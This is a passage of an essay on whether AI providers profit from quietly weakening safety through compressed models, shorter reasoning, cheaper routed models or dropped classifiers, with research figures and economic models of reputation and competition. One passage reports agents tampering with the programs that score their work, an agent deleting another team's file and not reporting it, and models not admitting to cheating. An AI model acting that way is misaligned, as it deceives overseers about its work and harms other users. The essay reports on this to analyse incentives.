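Most of these results come from simulations that round the cached numbers and then convert them back. Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5 7B in vLLM, a program that many hosts use to serve models, with each of its two 8-bit floating-point cache formats. The model refused 99 of 100 harmful requests with a 16-bit cache, 93 with the more precise 8-bit format and 69 with the less precise one. A simulated 8-bit cache had barely reduced this model's refusals on the same type of request, so the effect of a cache format can't be judged from the label "8-bit", just as the effect of compressing weights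 can't be judged from the label "4-bit". This was the only model they tested in vLLM, and it was the most fragile of the 11.

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to groups of numbers sharing a scale. As an invented example, suppose the largest values in a group run from −8 to 8. Four bits give 16 levels, spaced a little over 1 apart. Values between −0.3 and 0.3 can then all round to the same level, losing whatever they encoded. If a model's refusals depend on such small values while its ordinary writing depends mostly on the large ones, compression can remove the refusals and leave the writing almost intact.

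A host that looks for the damage can often repair it and keep nearly all of the saving. Keeping the first two of Qwen2.5 7B's 28 layers at 16 bits reduced the share of lost refusals on AdvBench from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. For several other models, giving each group of 64 numbers its own scale worked well and used about 3% more memory. Finding the right repair took about 35 minutes per model on one graphics chip, and the repairs slowed the service by less than 1%.

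### Shorter reasoning

Reasoning seems to matter most for safety when a model has to work out that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes tests in which pieces of a harmful request were scattered through a long text, so the model had to combine them to see the harm. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss gave a safe response in 27.0% of cases at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high.

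Reasoning at medium effort was less than half as long as at high effort. If a provider quietly lowered the setting from high to medium, the share of responses to requests like these that are not safe would rise from 19.6% to 35.4%. A further cut to low would raise that share to 73.0%. The effect was largest for requests whose pieces were hardest to put together. With more effort, the model identified the harm more often, which suggests that at low effort it often answered without working out what the request was. The paper limits this result to one type of request and does not extend it to all language models.

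For more direct requests, extra reasoning may change little. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a model's choice to refuse or comply is already strongly present when it starts reasoning, and that the reasoning that follows often has limited influence. The two results are consistent if a model recognises a plainly harmful request at once but needs time to recognise a disguised one. In that case, a provider could shorten the reasoning and still pass a safety test that uses only plainly harmful requests.

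The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) reports that models devoted a larger share of their reasoning to safety when they refused than when a jailbreak succeeded, and that this share shrank as the attacks became more complex. This correlation doesn't show that safety reasoning causes refusals, because a model already inclined to refuse will write more about safety.

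Some researchers have even found that reasoning makes models less safe. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reviews the conflicting results and suggests that they depend on the type of attack. Studies that found harm often used attacks aimed at the reasoning itself, while studies that found a benefit used more general attacks. In one study that found a benefit, attacks succeeded 34.9% of the time against the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 39.1% of the time against a version without reasoning. This difference is far smaller than the one between low and high effort in gpt-oss, so a provider can't assume that the gpt-oss figures apply to its own model.

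### Smaller models

The best way to isolate the effect of size is to compare models from the same family. In Xu and colleagues' tests of uncompressed models, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 refused 66.9% of HarmBench requests and the 7-billion version refused 62.5%. On AdvBench, they refused 98.8% and 99.0%. The HarmBench gap was slightly larger for Yi-1.5, whose 34-billion-parameter version refused 50.6% and whose 9-billion version refused 44.1%. In both families, a model several times smaller refused plainly harmful requests almost as often. These results don't show whether the same is true for jailbreaks or for agents, which act on a user's behalf over many steps.

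Model size mattered more once the cache was compressed. With a 4-bit cache, the larger Qwen2.5 model lost 1.4% of its HarmBench refusals and the smaller one lost 85.5%. The two Yi models differed much less, losing 9.9% and 11.3%. A host that combines a smaller model with heavy compression may therefore lose more safety than separate tests of each change would suggest.

Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted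 a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

Flash is Google's line of faster and cheaper models, but it differs from Neon in generation and training as well as size, so these figures do not isolate the effect of making a model cheaper. Google has not published either model's parameter count. Training may well be the main cause of the difference in the figures. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as concluding that training techniques substantially shape how models cheat, and that raw capability alone does not explain it.

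Comparisons within a generation also show smaller gaps. Gray Swan lists Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same month as Neon, at 18.6%. It lists two OpenAI models with the same date, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 0.8% and 1.1%. To learn how a router's choices affect safety, a tester would have to compare a flagship with the smaller model the router substitutes for it, using the same tasks and safeguards.

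If a provider moved a customer's requests from Neon to Flash, and the tasks resembled Gray Swan's, the customer would get an agent that cheats nearly eight times as often, whether because of its size or its training. The customer might not find out, since an agent that has cheated can appear to have finished the job. Asking the agent is not a reliable check. In experiments by AISI, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time.

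### Large commercial models

There is little public evidence about the largest commercial models. Kadadekar's and Kaya's tests of compressed weights covered models of up to about 7 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues' tests of compressed caches covered models of up to 72 billion. All three used open models, because outsiders can't compress a model whose weights the developer keeps private. Developers could run the same comparisons on their own models, but they have published few such results.

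The exact percentages probably don't carry over to other models. The larger Qwen model tolerated a compressed cache far better than the smaller one, and a much larger model may tolerate it better still. A developer can also train a model to run at low precision, which none of these tests covered. Classifiers outside the model, like Anthropic's, could block some of the dangerous answers that a weakened model no longer refuses to give, at least on the subjects they cover. A host that serves a downloaded model without such classifiers relies only on the model's own refusals.

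Whatever the model's size, each variant needs its own safety test. Each compressed copy has its own rounding errors, so testing the original does not show how the copy behaves. The same applies to a lower reasoning setting or a different model behind the router. Published safety results for a developer's flagship at high effort therefore do not show how safe the service is when customers get a different variant.

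A provider may not know that a cheaper variant is less safe. If it deploys a compressed copy after finding its quality unchanged, it may unintentionally lower the refusal rate. If it tells customers that they are getting the original, it is concealing the compression, but it may be as unaware of the drop in refusals as they are.

Buyers compare providers on price, speed and answer quality, all of which can stay the same or improve while safety falls. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B had the same BERTScore as the original, but its refusal rate on harmful requests was 21 percentage points lower. If the law firm's host switched to a copy with the same flaw, the summaries would be as good as before and the host would lose no business. A few hundred test requests would reveal the problem, but the host would have to pay for them, and the firm could not tell whether the host had run them.

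## When does it pay a provider to cut safety quietly?

Quietly cutting safety saves a provider money immediately, but the provider may lose customers later if someone finds out. Economists usually start with the case of a single sale, because the provider then has no later business to lose.

### A single sale

Dulleck and Kerschbamer consider a seller whose customers can neither verify which treatment they received nor hold the seller liable when it fails. The seller always delivers the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Customers expect this and pay only what the cheap treatment is worth to them. If that doesn't cover the seller's costs, trade stops.

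In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) works through such a market with figures common in economics lab experiments. Four sellers compete for four customers, and each customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem. The cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A customer gains 10 from a solved problem and nothing from an unsolved one, while one who stays away gets 1.6.

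Every seller uses the cheap treatment, which works half of the time, so a customer who pays a price *p* can expect to gain 5 − *p*. Buying is better than staying away as long as *p* is at most 3.4. Prices are whole numbers, and competition pushes them down to 3, the lowest that leaves a profit. On average, each customer earns 2 and each seller earns 1, for a market total of 12. If customers could verify the treatment, or if sellers had to solve the problem, each customer would earn 5 and each seller would still earn 1, for a total of 24.

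The sellers therefore gain nothing in the end from being able to cheat, but none can afford to stop. An honest seller would spend 4 per customer on average, and customers who expect the cheap treatment won't pay more than 3.4. A host that served 16-bit weights would also struggle to cover its costs if buyers assumed that every host was serving 4-bit ones.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that customers can tell whether they received some treatment; otherwise, the seller would provide none. An AI customer can see that an answer arrived but not whether a classifier checked it, so in a single sale a provider that cared only about profit would run no safeguards. But sellers have no reason to cheat when both treatments cost them the same, and the cheap probes that developers now use bring the cost of serving text with safeguards closer to the cost of serving it without them.

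People are often more honest than this theory predicts. When Erlei had people play both sellers and customers, markets without liability or verification did better than predicted, partly because some sellers cared about their customers' earnings. When the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both roles under the same rules, the sellers set prices too high, the customers predicted that sellers would cheat, and there were no sales.

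### Repeated sales

Most providers hope to keep their customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing future sales is enough to keep a firm honest without the courts. They assumed that if a firm cheats one customer, all customers find out and leave. Even then, the firm stays honest only if the future profits it would lose are larger than its one-time gain from cheating. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, the firm always cheats because it has no future profits to lose.

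An AI provider that quietly cuts safety may never be found out, and if it is, some customers may stay. Suppose the provider earns a margin *m* each month and could save *D* a month with a hidden cut. Let the detection probability *q* be the chance that someone discovers the cut in a given month, and *L* the share of its business that the provider would then lose. The discount factor *d* is what a dollar of next month's margin is worth today.

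If the provider makes the cut for one month, it gains *D*. Its business from next month onwards is worth

*dm* + *d*²*m* + *d*³*m* + … = *dm*/(1 − *d*).

The provider loses a share *L* of this with probability *q*, so honesty pays if

*q* × *L* × *d* × *m*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *D*.

The same condition applies to a provider that plans to keep the cut in place every month, if its margin and saving shrink in proportion when customers leave.

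A provider might have a margin of $1 million a month, a possible saving of $0.5 million from cutting safety, and a monthly discount factor of 0.98. Its future business is then worth 0.98/0.02 = 49 months of margin, or $49 million. If discovery would cost it all of that business, honesty is more profitable once the monthly chance of discovery, *q*, exceeds 0.5/49, or about 1%. At that rate, a cut would go unnoticed for about eight years on average. If discovery would cost only a tenth of the business, the threshold rises to about 10%.

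The discount factor *d* reflects both interest and the chance that the business continues. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) models a provider that can secretly replace the agreed model with a cheaper one, and treats the factor mainly as the chance that the relationship survives another round. Interest of 5% to 10% a year alone would give a monthly factor above 0.99, so a factor of 0.98 implies that between 1% and 2% of the business would end each month anyway. If customers can switch hosts by changing one setting, *d* might be only 0.9. Future business is then worth nine months of margin, and *q* must reach about 6% if every customer would leave, or 56% if a tenth would.

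A thin margin also weakens the incentive to be honest. Suppose a host spends $1 million a month on computing, earns $50,000 and could halve its computing costs with a 4-bit copy. Its future business is worth $2.45 million at a discount factor of 0.98, so even if discovery would drive away every customer, the chance of discovery, *q*, must reach about 20% to deter the cut. If only a tenth of customers would leave, the host would lose $245,000 and save $500,000, so the cut would pay even if discovery were certain. Klein and Leffler add that firms have more to lose when they have invested in something they cannot resell, such as a brand. A little-known host that rents its chips by the hour could close at almost no cost.

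Klein and Leffler also assume that customers know which firm cheated them. If they don't, the damage to reputation falls on the whole industry, and the firm that cheated bears only part of it. The law firm that reaches Llama through a reseller might blame a bad summary on Llama or the reseller instead of the host.

The same condition shows how much margin a provider needs. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the extra amount above cost that customers must pay to keep a seller honest when discovery would cost the seller its good name. In the notation used here, with *L* = 1, it is

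*m* ≥ (*D*/*q*) × (1 − *d*)/*d*.

With a discount factor of 0.98, the margin must be at least 2% of the saving if customers always discover a cut within a month. It must be about twice the saving if *q* is 1%, and about twenty times the saving if *q* is 0.1%. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something hard to detect even after purchase. At a detection probability of 0.1%, customers would have to pay the provider a margin of about $10 million a month to protect a safety measure that costs $0.5 million, and they would probably rather go without it or pay an inspector.

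Reputation also gives a provider a reason to be honest only if it expects future sales. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) explain why reputation fails in theory when everyone knows which sale will be the last. The seller will cheat in the last round, and because customers expect this however the seller behaves in the round before, the seller has no reason to be honest in that round either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. In their simulations, GPT-5.1 agents traded for 16 rounds, and letting customers recognise sellers who had cheated them had only small and inconsistent effects on fraud. This is weak evidence about companies, which rarely know when they will close and whose customers can talk to each other. But a host that is about to shut down or leave the market has less reason to be honest.

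Repetition can make cheating more attractive if each penalty makes the next one smaller. In the services that Shang and colleagues studied, a provider puts down a deposit, the service reruns a random sample of requests, and a provider caught cheating loses a fraction of its remaining deposit. The penalties shrink while the saving per request stays the same, so a deposit just large enough to deter a single act of cheating is too small to deter a provider that cheats every time. With checks on 1% of requests, a penalty of a fifth of the deposit and a discount factor of 0.95 per day, the deposit must be about 4% larger to deter continual cheating. Shang and colleagues estimate that providers on three existing services could gain 1.5% to 8% by cheating continually. A second scandal may likewise cost a provider less than the first if the customers who care most have already left.

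### Cuts that customers notice and cuts that they don't

The condition can rule out a cut in quality but allow a cut in safety that saves the same amount. The table uses invented figures for a provider with the same $49 million of future business.

| Hidden cut | Monthly saving | Chance of discovery per month | Share of business lost | Expected loss | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model with clearly worse answers | $500,000 | 20% | 30% | $2.94 million | No |
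| Compressed copy with equally good answers but fewer refusals | $500,000 | 0.5% | 10% | $24,500 | Yes |
| One classifier switched off | $10,000 | 0.1% | 10% | $4,900 | Yes |

Customers would probably notice the smaller model within months. A drop in refusals is harder to spot and mostly harms other people, so both *q* and *L* are likely to be lower for a cut in safety. In practice, *q* depends on what outsiders can test.

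For the classifier, the savings and the expected loss are closer together. If 30% of the business would leave instead of 10%, the expected loss rises to $14,700 and switching the classifier off no longer pays. When a safeguard costs very little to run, even a small chance of discovery can give the provider enough reason to keep it.

These figures measure the provider's private gain and exclude harm to others. One more successful attack that did $10 million of damage to strangers would raise the expected loss in the table only if customers left because of it or the provider had to pay.

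### What customers reward

Safety may also decline without the provider deciding to cut it. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying more for the measured tasks makes people work harder at them but draws time and attention away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity. This helps explain why an employer may do better with a fixed wage even when some of the work is easy to measure.

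AI customers can measure price, speed and benchmark scores, and they choose providers accordingly. OpenRouter's default routing, for instance, ignores refusals and safeguards. A host may therefore gain traffic when an engineer makes a model 5% faster, but it gains none when the engineer spends the same week checking whether the faster version still refuses harmful requests. The check may also find a problem that delays the release.

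The check may be cheap, but a provider that looks only at the scores its customers look at may never think of running it.

This argument applies when safety and the measured tasks compete for the same time or money, which they don't always do. For example, if a host has compressed its cache so heavily that ordinary answers get worse, customers' demand for quality gives it a reason to fix them, and the fix will probably restore some of the refusals too.

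Paying for results would not necessarily protect safety. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a client who hires an agent to do a task with a language model, where the agent secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens. The client pays according to the quality of the result, and at the right rate the agent switches to a better model when that is worth the cost. The main model assumes that the client can check results for free, and the paper's tests used exam-style questions with known answers. But a client can't check whether a service would have resisted an attack that never came, so such a contract would reward accuracy but not safety.

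### How customers pay

How customers pay determines which cuts are profitable. Suppose a customer uses 2 million tokens a month, which cost the provider $6 per million to generate. The customer pays either a flat $20 a month or $10 per million tokens. An honest provider earns $8 a month in both cases.

| Provider's choice | Profit with a flat fee | Profit with per-token billing |
|---|---|---|
| Full service | $8.00 | $8.00 |
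| Compressed copy that halves the cost per token | $14.00 | $14.00 |
| No safeguards (1% of the computing bill) | $8.12 | $8.12 |
| Less reasoning, so half as many tokens | $14.00 | $4.00 |
| Needless reasoning, so 50% more tokens | $2.00 | $12.00 |

Per-token billing therefore gives customers some protection against shortened reasoning. This may help safety on requests that a model has to reason about to recognize as harmful, as in the tests of gpt-oss at different effort levels. But neither form of payment protects customers against lower precision or weaker safeguards, because they pay the same price per token for a compressed copy of the model and nothing extra for a classifier that runs in the background.

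A drawback of per-token billing is that it rewards reasoning customers don't need. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a provider that charges 25% more than its cost. An answer with little reasoning costs the provider $0.25 and has 70% accuracy, while one with a lot of reasoning costs $1 and has 90% accuracy. For a user who values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, the extra 20 points are worth 40 cents but cost 75 cents to produce. The provider still prefers the longer answer, because it raises profit from about 6 cents to 25 cents. The user would be better off with the short answer but stays anyway, because the only competitor is worse value whether the answer is short or long. In experiments with open models, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that such a market could be up to 19% inefficient.

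With a flat fee, the same provider would choose the short answer and save 75 cents. That suits this user, but not one who values each percentage point of accuracy at 10 cents and would lose $2 worth.

Customers also can't always tell when a provider has padded the bill. Some services have a model solve a problem several times and take the most common answer, which researchers call self-consistency. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a provider can generate more solutions than its own stopping rule requires, then reorder them so that each one appears necessary. The record can be statistically indistinguishable from an honest one, so auditing it can't reliably reveal the padding.

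### When slowing the service pays

Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, examines flat subscriptions in more detail. A provider has a standard model and a slower, more expensive reasoning model. It decides which model tries a task first and how often to pass a failed task from the standard model to the reasoning model. After a failure, the user either tries again or gives up. Each attempt uses the provider's computing time and makes the user wait. If the user gives up, the provider incurs a penalty *P*, the future revenue it expects to lose because some disappointed users cancel.

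When both models are worth the wait, users keep trying until they succeed. The provider then chooses the model with the lower cost per success (the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it works), while users would choose the one with the shorter total wait. Suppose the standard model costs 1 cent, takes 10 seconds and succeeds half of the time, while the reasoning model costs 3 cents, takes 12 seconds and succeeds 80% of the time. The provider picks the standard model because it costs 2 cents per success and the reasoning model costs 3.75 cents. But users wait 20 seconds per success with the standard model and would wait 15 with the reasoning model.

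When only the reasoning model is worth the wait, users give up on the standard model unless the provider is likely enough to pass their task on to the reasoning model. The provider may still send everything to the standard model if *P* is low. Mahmood finds that the provider usually does best by sticking with one model, and that passing tasks on after a failure helps it only in some cases.

A provider can even gain by deliberately slowing its service. If the wait is long enough, users stop retrying after a failure, and the provider no longer pays for the retries. Let *c* be the cost of an attempt and *p* its chance of success. After a failed attempt, a user who keeps trying costs the provider another *c*/*p* on average, while a user who gives up costs it *P*. Slowing the service therefore pays when *P* is below *c*/*p* for the cheaper option.

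In the example above, that threshold is 2 cents. If one abandoned task in 10,000 leads to a cancellation that costs the provider $100 in future profit, *P* is 1 cent. Each task then costs the provider 1.5 cents on average instead of 2, and half of the tasks remain unsolved. If one in 1,000 leads to a cancellation, *P* is 10 cents and slowing the service loses money. Mahmood suggests that letting users choose the model or having providers offer guarantees could also prevent such slowdowns.

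The game is simplified. It has one provider and one user, the chance of success never changes, and the user knows the provider's routing policy, which real users don't. It also covers only failures that users notice. Someone who asks for a phishing email and gets one from a weakened model counts as a satisfied user, who neither tries again nor gives up. So even a provider with a high *P* has no reason in this game to avoid that kind of failure.

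### What holds providers back

A large developer that cuts safety on one product usually puts its other business at risk too. Suppose it could save $0.5 million a month on one service and earns $20 million a month from all its services. At a discount factor of 0.98, its future business is worth $980 million. Even if discovery would cost it only a tenth of that, honesty pays once *q* reaches about 0.5% a month, compared with 10% for the smaller provider. This advantage disappears if the developer makes the same cut everywhere, because the saving then grows with the business at risk.

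It is uncertain how much business a provider would lose after a safety scandal, and evidence from environmental violations is discouraging. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental rules lost about as much market value as they faced in legal penalties, which leaves little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the result and found the same pattern in newer data. Pollution mostly harms people other than the company's customers, and a missing classifier often does too. If AI customers react in the same way, *L* could be close to zero for some safety cuts, and the threat of fines would matter more than that of losing customers.

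Customers could react more strongly to a safety cut if the provider concealed it. A business that doesn't care much about the missing classifier may still leave a provider that lied about it, because the business can't know what else the provider has hidden.

Employees can raise the chance of discovery. Suppose that 50 people know about a cut and that each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5% a month. That is enough to deter the provider in the original example if it would lose at least a fifth of its business when discovered. At a host where only five people know, the chance is about 0.5%. But staff can report only what they recognise as a cut. A lower routing threshold or a new cache format may look like routine efficiency work to everyone involved, especially if nobody has tested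 how it affects safety.

Finally, weaker safeguards can lead to incidents that cost the provider money directly, through emergency repairs, lost working time and legal claims. If a cut raises the monthly chance of an incident by *x*, and an incident costs the provider *H*, honesty pays if

*q* × *L* × *d* × *m*/(1 − *d*) + *x* × *H* ≥ *D*.

Switching off the classifier that costs $10,000 a month would be unprofitable if doing so added a 0.05% monthly chance of a $20 million incident. A cut that saves $250,000 would have to add 25 times that risk to be unprofitable. *H* includes only what the provider itself pays, so if most of the damage falls on other people who can't recover their losses from the provider, it will count only a fraction of the real cost.

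## Does competition make the problem worse or better?

Competition can both strengthen and weaken a provider's incentive to cut safety secretly. Rivals hold down its prices, so it has less future profit to lose if someone discovers the cut. But they also give its customers an alternative, and they may test its service in the hope of winning those customers.

### Cheap copies and thin margins

George Akerlof's 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"* explains how hidden quality can drive good sellers out of a market. Buyers of used cars can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a price that reflects the average quality. Many owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less.

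Hosts of an open model could face the same problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of them serve the 16-bit version at a cost of $0.65 per million tokens and half serve a 4-bit copy at a cost of $0.30. Buyers value the full version at $0.80 and the copy at $0.40. If they can't tell which one they are getting, they will pay at most the average, $0.60. The honest hosts would lose at least five cents per million tokens, so they would leave or start compressing too. Buyers would then pay at most $0.40 for the copy, although they would have paid $0.65 for the full version.

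Price competition makes the problem worse. A host that compresses its model can charge $0.50 and still earn a good margin. Customers see the lower price but can't tell whether it comes from compression or from better software, which also lowers costs. An honest host efficient enough to match that price earns very little, which gives it more reason to start secretly compressing too.

### Customers who leave and rivals who test

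Competition thins a provider's margin, but customers with good alternatives are also more likely to leave a provider that cheated them. Suppose a host with no close rivals earns a margin of $1 million a month and would lose a tenth of its business if someone discovered a hidden safety cut. A host with many rivals earns only $200,000 but would lose half of its business. Each would lose $100,000 a month, so in this example the extra switching exactly offsets the thinner margin.

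However, customers who can switch easily also leave for other reasons. The lost business would be worth $4.9 million to the first host, with a monthly discount factor of 0.98, and $0.9 million to the second, with a factor of 0.9. Competition would therefore have to make discovery more than five times as likely to deter the same cut.

Customers also need an honest provider to go to, and in Erlei's market all four competing sellers cheated.

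Rivals could help by testing the safety of each other's services. They already publish comparisons of price and capability. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), for example, compares the company's Muse Ember with Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna on intelligence per dollar. A rival could just as easily send a few hundred harmful requests to a competitor's service and report how it responds.

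A host that exposes a rival's cheating might not gain much, though. If ten similar hosts serve the same model and one exposes another, the customers who leave will spread across the other nine. The host that ran the tests pays the whole cost and gets about a ninth of the benefit. It may even lose business if the scandal makes buyers distrust every host of that model. Some kinds of cheating, such as the padded reasoning in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, also leave little evidence for a rival's audit to find.

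### When competing firms pay for accidents

Competition can encourage safety when accidents hurt the competing firms. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use one developer's model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

The developer moves first and decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the developer, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally decides how much to sell. Only the agencies pay for accidents. The developer still has some reason to make the model safer, because the agencies will pay more for a safer one.

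Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples used. If the developer uses *n* examples and an agency adds *k*, the agency's cost per sale is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

Here *b* is the cost of accidents that training can prevent, and β is how quickly training prevents them. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general examples help less with an agency's particular tasks. Each agency aims for a total level of training, *k* + *n*^ρ, equal to

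(β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the cost of each example and *A* is how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs. If the developer has already gone beyond this level, the agency adds nothing.

Competing agencies set a higher safety target than would maximize their joint profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others, whose losses it ignores. By Tsoy's formulas, the target is about 53% above the level that maximizes the industry's profit when there are five agencies, their services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and β = 1.

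But more competition can also reduce safety. Each additional rival leaves an agency with fewer sales, so it gains less from making each one safer. With the same values, going from two agencies to ten lowers the target by a third. This can reverse when there are enough agencies, because one round of training by the developer benefits them all. The developer may then do enough that the agencies need to add nothing.

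The developer may also invest too little, because its training saves every agency money but it recovers only part of those savings through fees. With equal bargaining power between the developer and the agencies, a flat fee and a ρ of 0.5, the developer uses only a quarter as many examples as would maximize the industry's profit. With per-token fees, it uses about 18% as many in the case of the five agencies. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but each negotiates alone.

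As long as the agencies still add training of their own, this shortfall doesn't make the chatbots less safe, because the agencies make up the difference. This result depends on Tsoy's assumption that everyone knows what happened at the earlier stages. If the developer quietly switched off a classifier after agreeing on the fees, the agencies would keep paying the same fee and wouldn't know they had anything to replace.

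Tsoy also finds that if switching between rival developers is costly, competition lowers fees but doesn't change the amount of safety training. A rival's offer reduces what an agency will pay overall, but not how much more it will pay for a safer model. With lower fees, however, a developer has less profit to lose if its customers leave, so competition could make hidden cuts more tempting while leaving visible safety work unchanged.

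These results apply to lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become predictably rarer with more training. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

A developer may leave too much safety work to the firms that use its model, even when everyone can see how much it does itself. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines a developer and a specialist firm that adapts the developer's model for a particular use. The two firms first agree how to share the revenue, then the developer invests in safety, and finally the specialist adds to it. In the simplest version, the revenue equals the final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

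If the developer and the specialist share the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.4, which is below its current level. The developer can then add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The developer's profit rises to 0.2. The specialist's falls to 0.04, but it complies because that is still better than leaving the market. The requirement therefore lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

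With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A rule that covers both companies can avoid it. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both gain because each can rely on the other to do its share. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the agencies never reduces training by either side, although a very strict one could make them give up the technology. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and their treatment of competition and bargaining.

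The timing of the bargain seems decisive. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their revenue shares before the developer invests, so once the specialist is doing only the minimum, more work by the developer would reduce the specialist's costs but bring the developer nothing. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates its fee after investing, so it gets part of whatever it saves the agencies. If the developer and the specialist in the example negotiated a flat fee after the developer invested, the minimum would no longer give the developer a reason to stop, even with quadratic costs.

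Most AI customers pay a published price that doesn't change with the developer's latest safety work. This is closer to the arrangement that backfires. A large customer that renegotiates its contract every year may be closer to Tsoy's agencies, if it can find out what the developer has done on safety.

### How competitors choose the amount of computation

Competition also affects how much computation goes into each answer. In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco and colleagues model a market in which each provider chooses how much computation to use for a type of task, and users weigh answer quality against price to pick the best value. If users always choose correctly, the strongest provider wins all of the business. It then uses as much computation as it can while still offering better value than any rival could, because it profits from each extra token.

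In one example, a provider gives needlessly long answers. Users gain about $0.55 from a long answer and $1.09 from a short one, but the only rival can offer them at most about $0.38, so they stay with the provider even when its answers are long. If the rival's best offer rose to $0.60, the provider would have to return to short answers to keep its customers, so closer competition would prevent this waste.

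Having many competitors does not guarantee that providers will use the amount of computation that is best overall. Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated a market with nine small Llama and Qwen models answering school mathematics questions. Providers could generate several answers to each question and return the best. They settled on 16 answers per question, when two would have been best for users and providers together.

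The proposed remedy is an auction in which a user gives a platform some sample questions and each provider bids a price and a level of quality. The platform picks the bid with the largest difference between the value of the answers and the price. The winner is paid the value of its own answers minus the difference offered by the second-best bid. Since the price a provider bids doesn't affect this payment, it does best by bidding its true cost and choosing the most efficient amount of computation.

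In the example with two providers, the auction would change the outcome as follows.

| | Answer | Price | User's gain | Provider's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current market | Long | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Auction | Short | $0.90 | $0.50 | $0.65 | $1.15 |

The combined value to the provider and the user rises, but here the provider gets all of the gain and the user is slightly worse off. In the simulation with nine models, users got 29% more value and the providers' profit fell by 28%. With three reasoning models, users got 2.8% more value and the providers' profit tripled.

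A provider could promise good answers and then deliver poor ones, so the platform checks a sample and bases the payment on the quality it finds. If the winner in the table delivered answers worth $1.00 instead of the promised $1.40, its payment would fall from $0.90 to $0.50. The short answer costs $0.25 to produce, so cutting quality could save at most $0.25, less than the $0.40 lost in payment.

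This protects only the qualities the platform measures. If the platform scores mathematics and ignores refusals, a provider that pays for a good classifier has higher costs and the same score, so it may lose to a provider that doesn't pay for one. The platform could add harmful requests to its sample, but someone would have to decide how much a refusal is worth, and users may not value it at all.

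### Prices and losses in 2026

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second, partly because of aggressive price cuts. Its adjusted operating loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, although the two companies count sales through partners differently.

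Part of the pressure on prices came from Chinese competitors. OpenAI lowered the prices of two of its latest models after business customers moved some of their work to cheaper Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

Serving costs are large enough for small changes to matter. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* puts OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its services, at 39% in the first quarter, up from 33%. Direct costs therefore took about $3.5 billion of the $5.7 billion in revenue, and reducing them by a tenth would have saved about $350 million in three months.

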